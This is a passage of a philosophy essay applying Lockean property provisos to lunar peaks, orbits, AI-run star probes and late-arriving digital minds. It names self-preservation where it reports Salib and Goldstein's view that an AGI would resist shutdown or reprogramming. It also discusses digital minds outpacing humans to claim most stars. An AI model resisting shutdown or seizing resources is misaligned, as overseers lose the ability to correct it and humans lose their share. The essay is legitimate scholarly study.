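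According to *Lockean Theories of Property* (Widerquist, 2010), a survey of the rival interpretations, Locke left open whether payment can substitute for the resource. He wrote that labour gives a title "at least where" enough and as good remains. Some scholars take this to mean that where things are scarce, the taker must either compensate the others or get their consent. The survey also reports an example by Matthew Kramer that is a problem even for the strict reading. A hunter shoots a rhinoceros and leaves enough for everybody else to shoot one, but this does nothing for a neighbour who believes that rhinos are sacred and should be left alone. Similarly, leaving four ridges to build on does nothing for somebody who wants the Moon's ridges free of masts.

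### Nozick's comparison with common use

Under Nozick's version of the proviso, the operator may keep the ridges if nobody ends up worse off than they would have been had the ridges stayed in common use. In Cohen's example, someone who encloses a public beach and charges a dollar a day satisfies this proviso by keeping the beach so clean that every visitor would rather pay than have the old beach for free.

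The ridges could work in the same way. Because the sun sits so low at the poles, a mast shades whatever stands behind it, and crews who built wherever they liked would block each other's light. Suppose the mining crew could have drawn 10 kilowatts from a ridge in common use. The operator, having planned the whole layout, offers it 15 kilowatts at a price the crew would willingly pay for the extra power and for not having to bring its own masts. The crew then has no complaint. If the operator had laid a telescope wire instead, it would have no power to sell, and the crew would lose its 10 kilowatts. The operator would have to compensate the crew or give up its claim. Nozick's proviso therefore restricts the scientist more than the utility company, although the scientist may need far less ground.

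The result changes if we compare the crew's situation with a world in which nobody had ever owned anything. That world would probably have no rockets, and the crew would not be on the Moon, so it would have little ground to complain about losing a ridge. Milburn (2016), in *The demandingness of Nozick's 'Lockean' proviso*, finds that interpreters disagree about which comparison Nozick intended, and argues that he meant the world without any ownership.

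Spafford (2023), in *When ‘Enough and as Good’ is Not Good Enough*, objects that a good system doesn't justify everything that happens within it. Saving a patient's life justifies a surgeon in cutting open the patient's chest, but not in also leaving a toy car inside, because the toy car did nothing to save the patient. By the same reasoning, the benefits of private property justify the operator's claim only if that claim helps produce them. This objection seems right, and it leads back to the narrower question of what this operator's control of these ridges does for the crew.

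It also matters whether the operator needed to own the ridges to provide the power. Spafford argues that an appropriation changes only people's rights, and that a change in rights has no causal power, so it can't compensate anybody. On this view, the crew benefits from the panels, not from the operator's title to the ground beneath them. A defender of Nozick can reply that nobody would have paid for the panels without expecting others to respect the title, and that this expectation does have effects. That reply is fair, but it supports only the degree of security that persuaded investors to build, which might be a thirty-year lease rather than permanent ownership.

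### The water hole

Nozick holds that the proviso continues to limit an owner's rights after acquisition, so every title carries its "historical shadow." He says that nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever he likes. The same limit applies to someone who properly acquired one water hole among many, if all the others later dry up through no fault of his. If a person may not take all the water, he also may not take some of it and buy the rest. The owner of the only island in an area may not order a shipwrecked sailor off it as a trespasser.

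Suppose the operator had taken only one of five ridges, and dust from landing craft later ruined the panels on the other four. Crews at the pole would then need the operator's power to survive, and the operator could no longer charge whatever it liked. Nozick adds in a footnote that the desert case would be different if the water hole had survived because its owner took special precautions. An operator that had spent money on dust shields could presumably charge for them.

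Nozick insists that the owner in these cases never had a right to use the property in that way, so there is no right for an emergency to override. But the limit covers only harm caused by depriving people of what was taken. A medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals may refuse to sell it except on his own terms, because the chemicals remain available to everyone else. A firm that built a reactor at the pole out of ordinary materials could refuse to sell power from it for the same reason, even to a crew that would die without it. Many readers will find it odd that the two owners have such different duties to the same crew.

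Nozick expected the proviso to matter very little in practice. He thought only a catastrophe or a desert island could push anyone below the baseline, because even people without property live much better in a productive economy than they would if everything were still held in common. A polar base is much more like a desert island than like a productive economy.

Nozick's discussion of discoveries suggests a further limit. In his example, someone finds a substance in an out-of-the-way place, discovers that it cures a disease and takes the entire supply. Nobody is worse off at first, because nobody else would have found it. Over time, it becomes more likely that somebody would have, and Nozick suggests that the finder's right might weaken accordingly, for instance through limits on bequeathing the supply. He defends time limits on patents in a similar way. Everyone already knows where the sunlit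 ridges are, so the first operator's only advantage is that it got there sooner. If the next crew could not have arrived for ten years, the operator's presence does not make that crew worse off during those years, but it makes the crew much worse off afterwards. By Nozick's reasoning, the operator should then start to pay compensation or make room.

### Cohen's two farmers

Nozick compares the crew's position only with one in which the ridges stay in common use. Cohen argues that this choice is arbitrary. He first published a shorter version of the argument as *Nozick on Appropriation* (1985).

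Cohen imagines a world of two people who live off common land. A gets *m* bushels of wheat from it, and B gets *n*. A then takes all the land, or so much of it that B can't live off the rest, and offers B a wage of *n + p* bushels to work there. B has to accept. A organises the work well, so output rises, and A ends up with *m + q* bushels, where *q* is greater than *p* and *p* may be zero. Measured in wheat, B is no worse off, so A has satisfied Nozick's proviso. Cohen sets aside B's having to take orders from A, though he finds it extraordinary that libertarians give this so little weight.

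He then asks what would have happened if B had taken the land first. The table uses invented figures for Cohen's letters, with *m* = 100, *n* = 80, *p* = 5 and *q* = 30.

| Situation | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| The land stays in common use | 100 | 80 |
| A takes the land | 130 | 85 |
| B takes it and organises as well as A | 105 | 110 |
| B takes it and organises better than A | 140 | 125 |
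| B takes it but cannot organise | 100 | 80 |

If B is as good an organiser as A, A gets the larger gain only because A moved first. Cohen asks why B should have to accept a rule of "first come, first served". B may have held back out of consideration for A. If B is the better organiser, both would have more wheat with B in charge, yet Nozick's proviso still lets A keep the land. A can also keep most of the gain without being the one who raises output, by taking the land and having B design the new division of labour for the same wage.

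On the Moon, B might be a space agency that could have built on the ridges first but waited a few years so that scientists could study them undisturbed. An operator without that concern lands and puts up its masts. Nozick's proviso lets the operator keep the ridges as long as the agency can buy power on terms no worse than it would have had if the ridges had stayed in common use.

A defender of Nozick can answer that common use is the right comparison because A took away B's freedom to use the land and must make good that loss. B never had the extra 30 bushels that come from being in charge, and had no more right to them than A did. This answer works if the land was there for anyone to take, but Cohen replies that Nozick assumes this without argument. If the two had owned the land jointly, B could have refused permission and bargained for a larger share of the gain. Cohen thinks this matters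 even in the last row of the table, where B could have done nothing useful with the land. He has found a gap in Nozick's argument, though a joint owner's veto causes serious difficulties of its own.

Trade partly answers the complaint about waste. If B could manage the land much better, A would gain by leasing it to B, since together they would produce 265 bushels instead of 215. Cohen acknowledges this when he says A would have to be ignorant or irrational to refuse. But as the owner, A could demand most of the extra 50 bushels. Trade can lead to better management of the land, but it doesn't make it any fairer that A owned the land in the first place.

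Cohen's own approach also has a problem. He argues that if we compare A's taking with what B might have done, we should also compare it with an equal division of the land, or a socialist arrangement in which the two farm it together. Somebody would always have done better under one of these alternatives, so a proviso that protected everyone against all of them would condemn every economic system, including socialism. Cohen accepts this and concludes that we should stop judging economic systems by Lockean provisos. He regards John Rawls's difference principle as a better test. Under that principle, a system passes if its worst-off group is at least as well off as the worst-off group would be under any other system, even if that group would consist of different people. A Lockean can reasonably take the same result as a reason to keep a narrower baseline, but it doesn't show that Nozick's baseline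 is the right one.

### Having enough

Other versions of the proviso require that people have enough, regardless of how much they would have had otherwise. In *The Lockean Theory of Rights*, Simmons reads Locke as limiting each taker to a fair share, so that everyone else still has access to enough to make an independent living and govern their own lives. Nobody on Earth needs the lunar peaks for that, so at present the operator could keep them all. Once people settled at the pole and needed sunlight to support themselves, the operator would have to give some up. Offering the settlers jobs would not be enough, because they would then depend on the operator for their living.

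Fabian Wendt defends a different sufficiency proviso in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Libertarian property rights and the Lockean sufficiency proviso*. He argues that people need property because almost every project requires resources they can count on, and that anyone who defends property on this ground should also care whether everyone has enough of it to pursue projects. He applies the proviso to the practice of property as a whole rather than to individual takings, and people may get enough through gifts, trade or a basic income just as well as by taking unowned things. The operator would therefore owe nothing to the crew specifically. It might owe taxes if they were needed to bring everyone up to the threshold and could do so without defeating the point of having property.

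Critics have attacked the reasoning behind this position. *Why the Sufficiency Proviso Is Not Enough* (2024) argues that Wendt cannot consistently base his theory on the pursuit of projects and also stop at a sufficiency threshold. *The Tenuous Foundations of the Sufficiency Proviso* argues that his case for adding the proviso to libertarianism fails as it stands. The more immediate difficulty is that the proviso gives little guidance about the ridges, because two rich mining companies may both be far above any threshold and still have a serious dispute about who gets the only good site.

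Eric Mack, an American libertarian, derives a limit on owners from self-ownership. *The Self-Ownership Proviso* (Mack, 2009; first published in 1995) argues that self-ownership protects people's powers to act on the world around them as well as their bodies and talents, so an owner may not use property in a way that severely disables those powers. The operator may therefore shut the crew out of the ridges as long as the crew can run its drills on batteries or a reactor. It may not enclose the ground around the crew's base so that nobody can get out, or withhold power from people who have no other source. Mack considers this a limit on how owners may use their property, not on what they own.

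His proviso does not depend on guesses about what would have happened if the ridges had stayed in common use, so it avoids Cohen's complaint about the baseline. It also gives the crew very little, because a company that loses a profitable site has not lost its power to act on the world, even if the first operator did nothing to earn the site except arrive sooner.

### Depending on someone else's choice

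Van der Vossen (2020), in *As Good As ‘Enough and As Good’*, centres the proviso on freedom. As Spafford explains the view, people are "subjected" when their ability to exercise a right, such as the right to acquire property, depends on someone else's choices. A taking is legitimate only if it leaves others no more subjected than they would be without any appropriation. Van der Vossen thinks even a fully owned world can pass this test, because if many employers compete for workers, no single employer can prevent a newcomer from earning property.

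The single operator on the ridges fails this test, because the crew can get sunlight only if the operator agrees. Selling the power cheaply would not help, because the operator could change its mind. Several independent operators, each willing to deal with newcomers, might pass. Unlike Nozick's proviso, van der Vossen's therefore gives the operator a reason to leave some ridges to competitors.

Spafford argues that the proviso forbids people from taking everything, however many competitors there are. Suppose X and Y have taken all the ridges between them, and Z arrives afterwards. If neither will deal with Z, Z can acquire nothing. If only Y will, Z depends on Y. So Z is free only if both are willing. But this puts Y in X's power. If X refused to deal with Z, Z would depend on Y alone, so Y's taking would violate the proviso and Y would own nothing. Since Y's ability to acquire a ridge depends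 on X's choice, X's taking has subjected Y and is also illegitimate. Adding a third owner, W, moves the problem back a step. If W is willing to deal with Z, Y no longer depends on X, but X now depends on W. The argument has the same structure as Nozick's zip-back. Spafford concludes that early takers must leave latecomers at least an equal share to appropriate.

This argument is hard to believe when there are thousands of owners. Y's title is at risk only if a long series of other people all refuse, and a freedom that fails only in such unlikely circumstances seems secure enough. Van der Vossen similarly suggests that people are subjected if they depend substantially on others. Spafford replies that whether someone's dependence is substantial varies with how we describe the right in question. If somebody else eats a person's acorn, that person can still eat acorns, but not that one. Spafford's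 objection is much stronger at the lunar pole than in a large labour market, because there might be only three or four owners, and one refusal could decide whether a newcomer has any choice at all.

### Licences and payments

Elvis and colleagues reject the rule that the first user keeps the peaks. They compare it to letting the first guests at a party claim all the food and drink because they have fast cars. They also warn supporters of the rule that nobody yet knows who will reach which resource first. A country that secured the peaks under this rule might find that others had used it to take nearly everything else.

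They suggest licences that expire or need regular renewal, so that nobody can hold a peak permanently. A modest scheme would share access among those with the technology to use it. A more ambitious scheme would also compensate states that can't yet reach the Moon, with more compensation for those that lose more. Compensation could be money, debt relief or a transferable right to another scarce resource, on the Moon or elsewhere.

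The obvious objection to the ambitious scheme is that it compensates states that nobody has harmed, since a country without rockets can't use the peaks whether or not someone else occupies them. By Nozick's standard, this objection succeeds until the country could have reached the peaks itself. Elvis and colleagues answer that the treaty calls the exploration and use of space "the province of all mankind", so every state already has a claim. If they are right, the payment is closer to rent than to damages. The modest scheme doesn't depend on states already having a claim. Nozick's reasoning about discoveries can justify a time limit, which would also fit van der Vossen's view, provided that the licences did not all go to one operator.

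Both schemes could go wrong. Payments might buy off governments that would otherwise have tried to protect the Moon. If the authorities gave great weight to the wishes of whoever was already on a ridge, states would have a reason to occupy ridges early, in the hope of selling their consent to development later. Whoever ran the system would also have to avoid simply serving the most powerful states.

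Elvis and colleagues doubted that states would agree on a new treaty, so they also proposed two informal standards for science on the peaks. An experiment's impact should be proportional to its scientific purpose, and those who run it should take reasonable steps to avoid shutting others out. Other scientists could judge whether a project met the standards. There is a precedent in the International Court of Justice's 2014 ruling that Japan's whaling programme in the Antarctic was not for the purposes of scientific research. The court ordered Japan to stop the programme. The standards would expose an operator that used a telescope as a pretext for holding a ridge, but they would not settle a dispute between two operators with equally good reasons to be there.

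### Crowded orbits

Low orbits around Earth are a second scarce site, and they are already getting crowded. Mocrei-Rebrean (2022), in *The Lockean Proviso and Orbital Sustainability*, treats them as a global commons, like the high seas, and applies Locke's proviso to the companies that use them. Every additional satellite increases the risk of collisions, even though it does not close off the orbit to others. A collision scatters debris that endangers everyone else at similar altitudes, sometimes for decades.

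Nozick's baseline is awkward to apply to orbits. He asks whether a taking leaves others worse off than if the resource had stayed in common use, but common use fills an orbit with debris. The American philosopher David Schmidtz, in *When Is Original Appropriation Required?* (1990), argued that leaving a scarce resource open to everyone may ruin it, so the proviso can require people to appropriate it to preserve something for others. The proviso mostly restrains an operator who wants exclusive control of the ridges, but in orbit it may favour giving operators exclusive rights to particular altitudes, provided that they keep the orbits usable and compensate those they shut out.

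Mocrei-Rebrean considers a Pigouvian tax, which charges polluters for the harm they do to others without forbidding the activity. It would give operators a reason to launch fewer satellites and remove dead ones. He accepts that the long-run damage from debris is almost impossible to quantify, and that nobody can effectively force states to pay for it. A tax alone would also not satisfy Nozick's proviso. Nozick requires compensation to reach the people made worse off by the taking, whereas a tax goes to whichever government collects it.

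Recent filings have made these questions more pressing. In December 2025, a Chinese institute filed plans with the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, for two constellations of 96,714 satellites each. In January 2026, SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch up to a million satellites to serve as data centres, many of them in orbits with almost constant sunlight. Fewer than 20,000 working satellites were in orbit at the time.

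Under the telecommunication union's rules, later applicants generally have to avoid interfering with those who filed earlier. This comes close to the "first come, first served" rule that Cohen objected to, and it can protect an operator that has not yet launched anything. An operator has seven years to put its first satellite into service and another seven to complete the constellation, and it must reduce its claim if it falls short. A filing alone would earn nothing under Locke's theory, because the operator's only labour so far is paperwork. Yet for several years the filing can oblige a rival with satellites ready to launch to plan around a constellation that may never exist.

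## An AI system reaches a star before any human

Suppose a company sends a probe to a star ten light years away, at a tenth of the speed of light, with an AI system in charge. The journey takes a century, so everybody who worked on the launch is dead when the probe arrives. If the system sends a question home, it must wait twenty years for an answer. It surveys the planets, chooses a small moon rich in metal and turns part of it into ten thousand solar collectors. Fifty years later, a human crew arrives and wants some of the power.

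The reasoning that limited the mining company to its water and its working site applies here too. The AI system's work could give somebody a title to the collectors and perhaps to the orbits they need, but hardly to the star. It is less clear who would hold that title. In section 28, Locke says that the grass his horse has bitten, the turf his servant has cut and the ore he has dug himself all become his. If the AI system is like the horse or the servant, the title would go to whoever it works for. If it is like Locke, the title would be its own.

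### The horse

What someone digs with a spade belongs to the digger, because a spade does no labour of its own. The company's probe is different, since no human chose the moon or designed the collectors. Locke's horse is a closer comparison, because it picks its own grass. Locke says that "the labour that was mine" gave him the grass his horse bit, the turfs his servant cut and the ore he dug, but he doesn't explain how a horse's grazing can be its owner's labour. On Simmons's reading, labour counts because it brings things into somebody's plans, so the grazing counts for the person who put the horse on the common to feed it. By the same reasoning, the collectors carry out the company's plan, because the company sent the system to build them at this star, even though the system worked out the details.

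The company's plan also limits its claim. If the system finishes early and sends copies of itself to three more stars, the company has no project of its own there to support a claim. The company could have told the system to use whatever it found, but an instruction that broad starts to resemble Crusoe's declaration that the whole continent was his.

The engineers who built the probe might claim a share of the star. In section 43 of the Second Treatise, Locke credits the value of a loaf to the people who broke the oxen and dug the iron for the plough, as well as to the ploughman. He doesn't conclude that they own part of the loaf, and presumably somebody had paid them. Salaried engineers are in the same position, since they too have been paid for their work.

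Vallentyne notes that almost all libertarians would treat abandoned artefacts like natural resources. On that view, if the company had gone bankrupt during the century and left no successor, the probe and its collectors would be unowned, and the crew could take them over subject to whatever proviso applies. That seems acceptable if the AI system has no moral standing, but if it does, the crew would be taking possession of somebody.

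Treating the system as a tool also removes a limit Locke relied on. In section 36, he argues that early takers could not crowd out their neighbours, because no one could subdue everything by labour or consume more than a small part. A company whose probes build more probes could occupy a million stars without further human effort, so the proviso itself would have to prevent the crowding out.

### The servant

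Later in the *Second Treatise* (section 85), Locke describes a servant as a free man who sells his service for a set time in exchange for wages. Such a servant starts out owning his labour and agrees to give up what it produces. If the AI system is a servant in this sense, the company owns the collectors only because the system agreed to build them for it.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively propose that an AI capable of informed consent should not be used for work without it. They add that consent is not always enough protection, especially if someone has engineered the AI to give it. If employers wanted unusually compliant workers, one such mind could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass.

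Vallentyne accepts that self-owners may sell themselves into slavery, because a well-informed decision to do so is an exercise of autonomy. On this view, a system that owned itself could sign away every star it reached. But the company may have decided, through training, what the system would want to sign. Although an agreement between strangers is some evidence that each expects to gain by their own standards, an agreement with a system whose standards the company set may be evidence only that the training worked.

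A defender of the company can reply that nobody chooses their own upbringing, and Bostrom and Shulman themselves think that designing an AI to have specific motivations is not generally wrong. A system that likes building collectors may have a very good life. This is a reasonable defence of creating the system and letting it work, but it gives less support to the company's title, which depends on a transfer from the system to the company in which the company arranged both sides. The title would seem stronger if the system received a share of the power to spend on its own projects and if the contract ended at some point.

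### Owning what one has made

The company can also argue, without relying on consent, that it owns the system because it made it, and therefore owns what the system builds.

Locke faced a version of this argument about children. Sir Robert Filmer, a seventeenth-century defender of absolute monarchy, held that a father has absolute power over his children and that kings inherit this power from Adam. In *Of Adam's Title to Sovereignty by Fatherhood*, a chapter of the *First Treatise* (1689), Locke considers the best reason he has heard for a father's power, that fathers give their children life. He replies that someone who gives a thing does not always have a right to take it back. He also denies that parents make their children. Making a living creature, he argues, means fashioning its parts, fitting them together and putting a soul into them, but no father can list the parts of his child's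 body, say how this "engine" thinks, or mend it when it goes wrong. Making something so intricate would also require a design, and Locke says most fathers are thinking only of their present appetite. He concludes that children are God's workmanship. Even if parents did make them, he adds, the mother would have at least an equal share, because she supplies the materials and carries the child.

AI developers fit this account of a maker better than parents do, because they intend to produce a system and choose its general structure. But they do badly on Locke's test of understanding, because training adjusts billions of numerical settings automatically, and developers often cannot say how those settings produce a particular decision or where a fault lies. If supplying materials gives someone a share, the people whose writing the system learned from would have one. Locke's first reply also applies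 to digital minds, since a company does not keep a right to end a mind just because it brought that mind into existence.

The test of understanding can't be what matters, though. Desyllas (2025), in *A Critique of Nozick's Comments on Parental Obligations and Children's Rights*, collects Nozick's objections to it. People constantly make things by starting processes they don't fully understand, and Locke still thinks they own the results. Saying that God is the true maker of children doesn't help either, because God would equally be the maker of the plants and animals that Locke lets people own. The test has an even stranger result for digital minds, which would be safe from their developers only until the developers understood them well enough to repair them. This follows from Locke's concession that someone who really could frame a living creature "might indeed have some pretence to destroy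 his own workmanship".

Franklin-Hall (2012), in *Creation and Authority*, argues that Nozick misreads Locke. On this interpretation, a creator brings a thing into existence and determines its nature and proper purposes, while a producer only rearranges existing materials and must respect those purposes. Locke is denying that parents have a creator's unlimited authority, and he could have said the same about a farmer and his crops. He has a separate argument for why people may own crops but not children. God made rational beings as equals, so none exists for another's use.

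This interpretation makes Locke more consistent, but developers seem to decide the purposes of the minds they build. Franklin-Hall raises this problem in a footnote and suggests that Locke might answer that humans are God's workmanship, so whatever they make is also God's. He admits that this would make the original argument largely unnecessary. Readers who don't share Locke's theology need a different answer anyway. They can keep the idea that rational beings don't exist for one another's use, which counts against owning a rational machine however thoroughly someone designed it.

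According to Desyllas, Nozick saw four ways for a Lockean to deny that parents own their children. Something about children might make them impossible to own, the rule that makers own what they make might not extend to children, something might disqualify parents in particular, or parents might not be the makers. Nozick thought the last two unpromising. Developers would have even more trouble than parents in denying that they are makers, so any protection for a digital mind has to come from its nature or from a limit on the rule. Nozick never worked out either idea, but in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) he concluded firmly that even if parents had a child only to get a slave, and even if a slave's life is better than none, the child does not owe them a slave's obedience or whatever it would have conceded in bargaining before conception. A company makes the same kind of claim as these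 parents if it says a digital mind owes it obedience because the mind would not exist without it.

In *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989), the political philosopher Susan Moller Okin used the case of children to argue against Nozick's whole theory. The theory lets people own what they make from resources to which nobody else has a claim. Okin argued that a mother therefore owns her child, because she makes it with her own body from a tiny amount of material that is plentiful and otherwise useless. Since everybody has a mother, nobody would begin life as a self-owner, although the theory assumes that everyone does. In *An Alleged Contradiction in Nozick's Entitlement Theory*, Andersson (2007) gives a more cautious version, that the mother owns the child at least until it develops certain properties and capabilities.

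Okin's argument is a reductio, which refutes a theory by deriving something absurd from it. Humans could own every digital mind and still own themselves, so the argument doesn't directly refute the company's claim. But if makers always own what they make, mothers own their children, including the company's directors. The company therefore needs an exception for children. It could exempt all beings that can reason and choose, but that would include any digital mind that can do so. If it instead exempts only beings that were born, it needs to explain why birth matters so much. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that how two beings came into existence makes no difference to their moral status if they have the same functionality and the same conscious experience.

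On Andersson's cautious version, ownership lasts only until a mind has the right capabilities, so the company might launch a tool that becomes a self-owner on the way. The system would then acquire the collectors for itself, as Locke did his ore, but it would have built them with the company's equipment and might owe the company rent or the cost of the probe. The company might also claim the processors on which the system runs. Vallentyne assumes that a person's body is part of the person. A self-owning system would need a similar assumption about its hardware, because otherwise the company could end its life by repossessing the processors.

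### Who can own, and who can be wronged

For Vallentyne, agents own themselves because they can make autonomous choices. Infants cannot, and some writers conclude that infants have no rights. Vallentyne (2003) disagrees in *The Rights and Duties of Childrearing*. If someone injures a child, he argues, compensation is due to the child, and the duty would remain even if every adult agreed to ignore it. He distinguishes rights that protect choices from rights that protect interests. Beneficial surgery on a four-year-old who objects does not violate her rights, though it would normally violate an adult's, while pointless surgery violates the child's rights even if she agrees to it. He calls full ownership of a child with moral standing "grossly implausible", but allows that someone might own a zygote if it has no moral standing. Elsewhere he extends self-ownership in this interest-protecting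 sense to animals.

Other libertarians set stricter conditions. In *The Ethics of Liberty*, Rothbard finds some truth in the quip that we will recognise the rights of animals when they petition for them. He says visitors from Mars would presumably have human rights if they were conscious and rational, could communicate with us and could take part in the division of labour. A digital mind could meet all of those conditions. In a passage quoted by the Mises Institute, Rothbard treats parents as trustees of their children until the child leaves or "runs away" from home. If the same test applied to AI, a system could gain self-ownership by escaping. Leaving home may be evidence that a child can direct its own life, but a probe can stop following commands simply because its antenna is broken.

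Locke based moral standing on reason rather than species. As Franklin-Hall explains, Locke thought that a monkey able to reason about general ideas would be subject to the moral law and in that sense a man. Locke also thought that cleverer people have no right to rule simpler ones, because everyone who can grasp the law has the same standing. A digital mind that reasoned well enough could therefore be a human's equal, but even far superior reasoning would give it no right to rule humans.

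These views give different answers for systems that have only one of the two qualities, sentience or agency. Suppose the probe carries a thousand simple digital minds that can enjoy and suffer but can't form plans. Like newborn babies, they couldn't appropriate a collector. Yet on Vallentyne's view their interests give them rights, so they are claimants, and the crew may not take all the power and leave them to suffer. Somebody would have to look after their share. Vallentyne gives the right to raise a child to whoever would best serve the child's interests, with no special priority for the people who produced it. By that standard, the developer could be the guardian of these minds only if nobody better was willing.

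Suppose instead the system plans over centuries and keeps its agreements but feels nothing. Rothbard requires consciousness, so he would exclude it. Locke might not, since he emphasizes reason. Vallentyne gives a lack of sentience as an example of why something might lack moral standing, but he also describes agents as having standing, so his view doesn't clearly settle the matter. If sentience is necessary for standing, the system is like a corporation in that people may find it useful to let it hold property but would wrong nobody by leaving it nothing.

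### Property for the sake of peace

Current law treats the system as a tool. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Salib and Goldstein, observes that AI systems have no legal rights or duties and belong to the companies that create them. Several American states have passed laws to stop courts or agencies from changing this. A 2022 Idaho statute denies personhood to artificial intelligence, along with animals and inanimate objects. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person in 2024. In 2017, the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons", mainly so that they could be liable for damage, but the European Commission did not take up the idea.

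Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty preserves the ownership of objects that people launch into space, including objects they land or construct on a celestial body. This protects the company's title to the probe, but less clearly its title to ten thousand collectors made from a distant moon. The ban on national appropriation would still be an obstacle to claiming the moon itself.

Salib and Goldstein want the law to let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for damages. Their argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. They say such systems need not be conscious. Under present law, a company has reason to switch off or reprogram an AGI whose goals differ from its own. The AGI has reason to resist, because it could not achieve its goals once switched off or reprogrammed. The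 company and the state then have reason to use greater force. Salib and Goldstein model this conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best to disable the other first, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace.

They argue that giving AI systems only a right not to be switched off would not solve the problem. Humans could not credibly promise to respect that right as the systems became more capable, and any benefit to one side would come at the other's expense. Trade, however, benefits both sides. For example, humans might give an AGI computing power in exchange for a cancer treatment. Each exchange creates only a little wealth, but over the long run peaceful trade would be worth far more to either side than destroying the other. To trade, the AGI needs property rights, because a contract is worthless to a party that can't keep what it earns. Corporations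 already have these rights, though they aren't human.

This is an argument about what makes humans safer, so it doesn't show that an AI system is entitled to anything. If humans could get the same safety more easily in another way, the case for AI property would disappear, but a self-owner would still have a claim to its collectors. The argument also supports some kinds of property better than others. An AGI must be able to keep its wages in order to trade, but that doesn't mean it must be able to claim unowned stars. Bostrom and Shulman warn that a society with access to unclaimed resources in space could quickly dwarf one without it and leave it powerless in a conflict. A party that strong has less to fear from a war and may have less need for anything its trading partner sells. Salib and Goldstein think humans could keep a comparative advantage in some work even if AI became better at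 everything, because an AI's time might be too valuable to spend on lesser tasks. That gives humans something to sell, but it doesn't guarantee a price they can live on. On grounds of safety alone, there is a reasonable case for letting AI systems own what they earn while limiting their claims to unowned resources.

### When digital minds are faster

People who expect to arrive first have reason to favor a weak proviso. But digital minds will probably reach most stars before humans, since software needs no air, food or return trip. If digital minds can own things for themselves, a weak proviso would favor them over humans at those stars.

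Suppose a million stars are within reach and humans would eventually use a thousand of them, but a fleet of self-owning digital minds claims all million first. Under Rothbard's rule, the fleet owes humans nothing for the stars it has put to use. It could satisfy Nozick's proviso by giving humans a thousand stars or fewer, because under common use the digital minds would have competed with them for the same stars. The fleet would keep at least 999,000. A sufficiency proviso might give humans even less. The sun puts out roughly twenty trillion times as much power as humanity now uses, so the fleet could argue that people with one solar system already have enough.

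Some of Locke's own arguments would also favour the fleet. He says in section 34 that God gave the world to "the Industrious and Rational". In section 41 he says that a king in America, with a large and fertile territory, is worse fed, housed and clothed than a day labourer in England. Locke uses the comparison to show how much of the value of land comes from labour, but it also suggests that people who leave land unimproved have little to lose from enclosure. A digital mind could likewise argue that humans who only look at the stars would lose little if it claimed one.

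Vallentyne's objection to rewarding the luck of the first claimant applies equally when that claimant is a machine. An egalitarian proviso would give humans a claim to a share of the million stars, even though they could never have arrived first and the fleet had left them better off than before. The size of that share depends on how many digital minds also receive one.

A strong proviso is not correct just because humans would benefit from it, but that benefit makes it harder for them to defend a weak one sincerely, because they would have to accept the weak rule even when they arrive second. A proviso protects humans only if the fleet chooses to follow it or somebody can enforce it, and here Salib and Goldstein's question about incentives matters more than any theory of title.

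Treating AI systems as tools that can never own anything would not necessarily avoid the problem, because every star the fleet reached would then belong to the fleet's human owners. If those owners were the shareholders of one company, the other eight billion people would still be too late to claim those stars. Under a weak proviso, they would have no better claim against the company than they would have had against the AI systems.

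## Digital minds come into existence after everything is claimed

Suppose humans reach the stars first. They divide the accessible universe among all ten billion people alive, two galaxies each, and their claims meet every condition of a good title apart from the proviso. A year later, a laboratory on Mars starts up a digital mind that can plan, keep agreements and own things, but every star already has an owner.

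The crew at the lunar pole could complain that the operator had taken away a freedom they used to have. This mind cannot make that complaint, because it did not exist when the stars were free to take. Whether it has any complaint depends on whom the proviso protects. Some philosophers count only those alive when the taking happens. Others require each generation to leave enough for the next, or treat the proviso as a condition that owners must keep meeting for as long as they hold the property.

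### Counting only the living

The owners can argue that nobody can wrong a being that doesn't exist. Steiner and Vallentyne (2009), in *Libertarian Theories of Intergenerational Justice*, trace this argument to the view that rights protect choices, which libertarians have almost always taken to mean the choices of beings that can choose now. If rights protect interests instead, future beings can have rights, since actions today affect interests they will have later. Steiner and Vallentyne know of no libertarian who accepts the interest view, because it would allow people to use force on a competent adult for his own good, for instance to stop him smoking. Vallentyne's compromise, which puts an adult's choices first but protects the interests of infants, would also give rights to future digital minds.

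It is hard to believe that the date someone comes into existence matters so much. Clark Wolf's *Intergenerational Justice* repeats the philosopher Joel Feinberg's case of a man who hides a bomb in a kindergarten and sets the timer for six years. The children it kills did not exist when he set it, but he plainly wrongs them. Wolf's *Environmental Ethics, Future Generations and Environmental Law* adds a case about property. Before Beth is born, Alph arranges for his own children to get money that will be hers when she reaches a certain age. Alph is dead by the time the money moves, but he has still robbed Beth. Wolf concludes that an act can be wrong because it violates rights that people will have once they exist.

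The case of Beth assumes that the money is due to her. The owners of the stars can agree that nobody may rob the unborn and still deny that an unborn mind is owed a share. But the mind's late arrival is not a good enough reason to deny it. If the owners left enough for one another because no human made the stars, the same reason applies to someone who arrives a year later. In *The Institution of Property*, Schmidtz quotes the philosopher John Sanders, who asked what argument could require people to leave enough for their contemporaries while "shrugging off such concern for future generations".

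The owners could also deny that Locke required anyone to leave enough for others. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron reads "at least where there is enough, and as good" as a sufficient condition for ownership, not a necessary one. Layman (2015), in *Sufficiency and freedom in Locke's theory of property*, sets out the case for this reading. The words "at least where" leave open that people may also come to own things where the condition isn't met. A few paragraphs later, Locke discusses how much one person may take as if he were raising the question for the first time, and the only limit he gives is that nothing may go to waste. He also puts each person's own survival first, so he could hardly forbid people to take what keeps them alive when resources are scarce.

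On Waldron's reading, latecomers have only a right of charity, which lets people in desperate need use the property of others to survive. This right might give a digital mind enough electricity to keep running, but it would not give it a star. Layman finds the textual argument for this reading compelling but admits that it has persuaded few people. However, Locke says that nobody had reason to complain while plenty remained, which suggests that people did have reason once it no longer did.

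### Leaving enough for the next generation

Suppose the owners accept that they should have left enough for latecomers when they took the resources. Sanders objected that if a taker must leave enough and as good for every future generation, hardly anyone may take more than a tiny bundle of goods. Waldron made the starker point that people who may appropriate nothing will starve.

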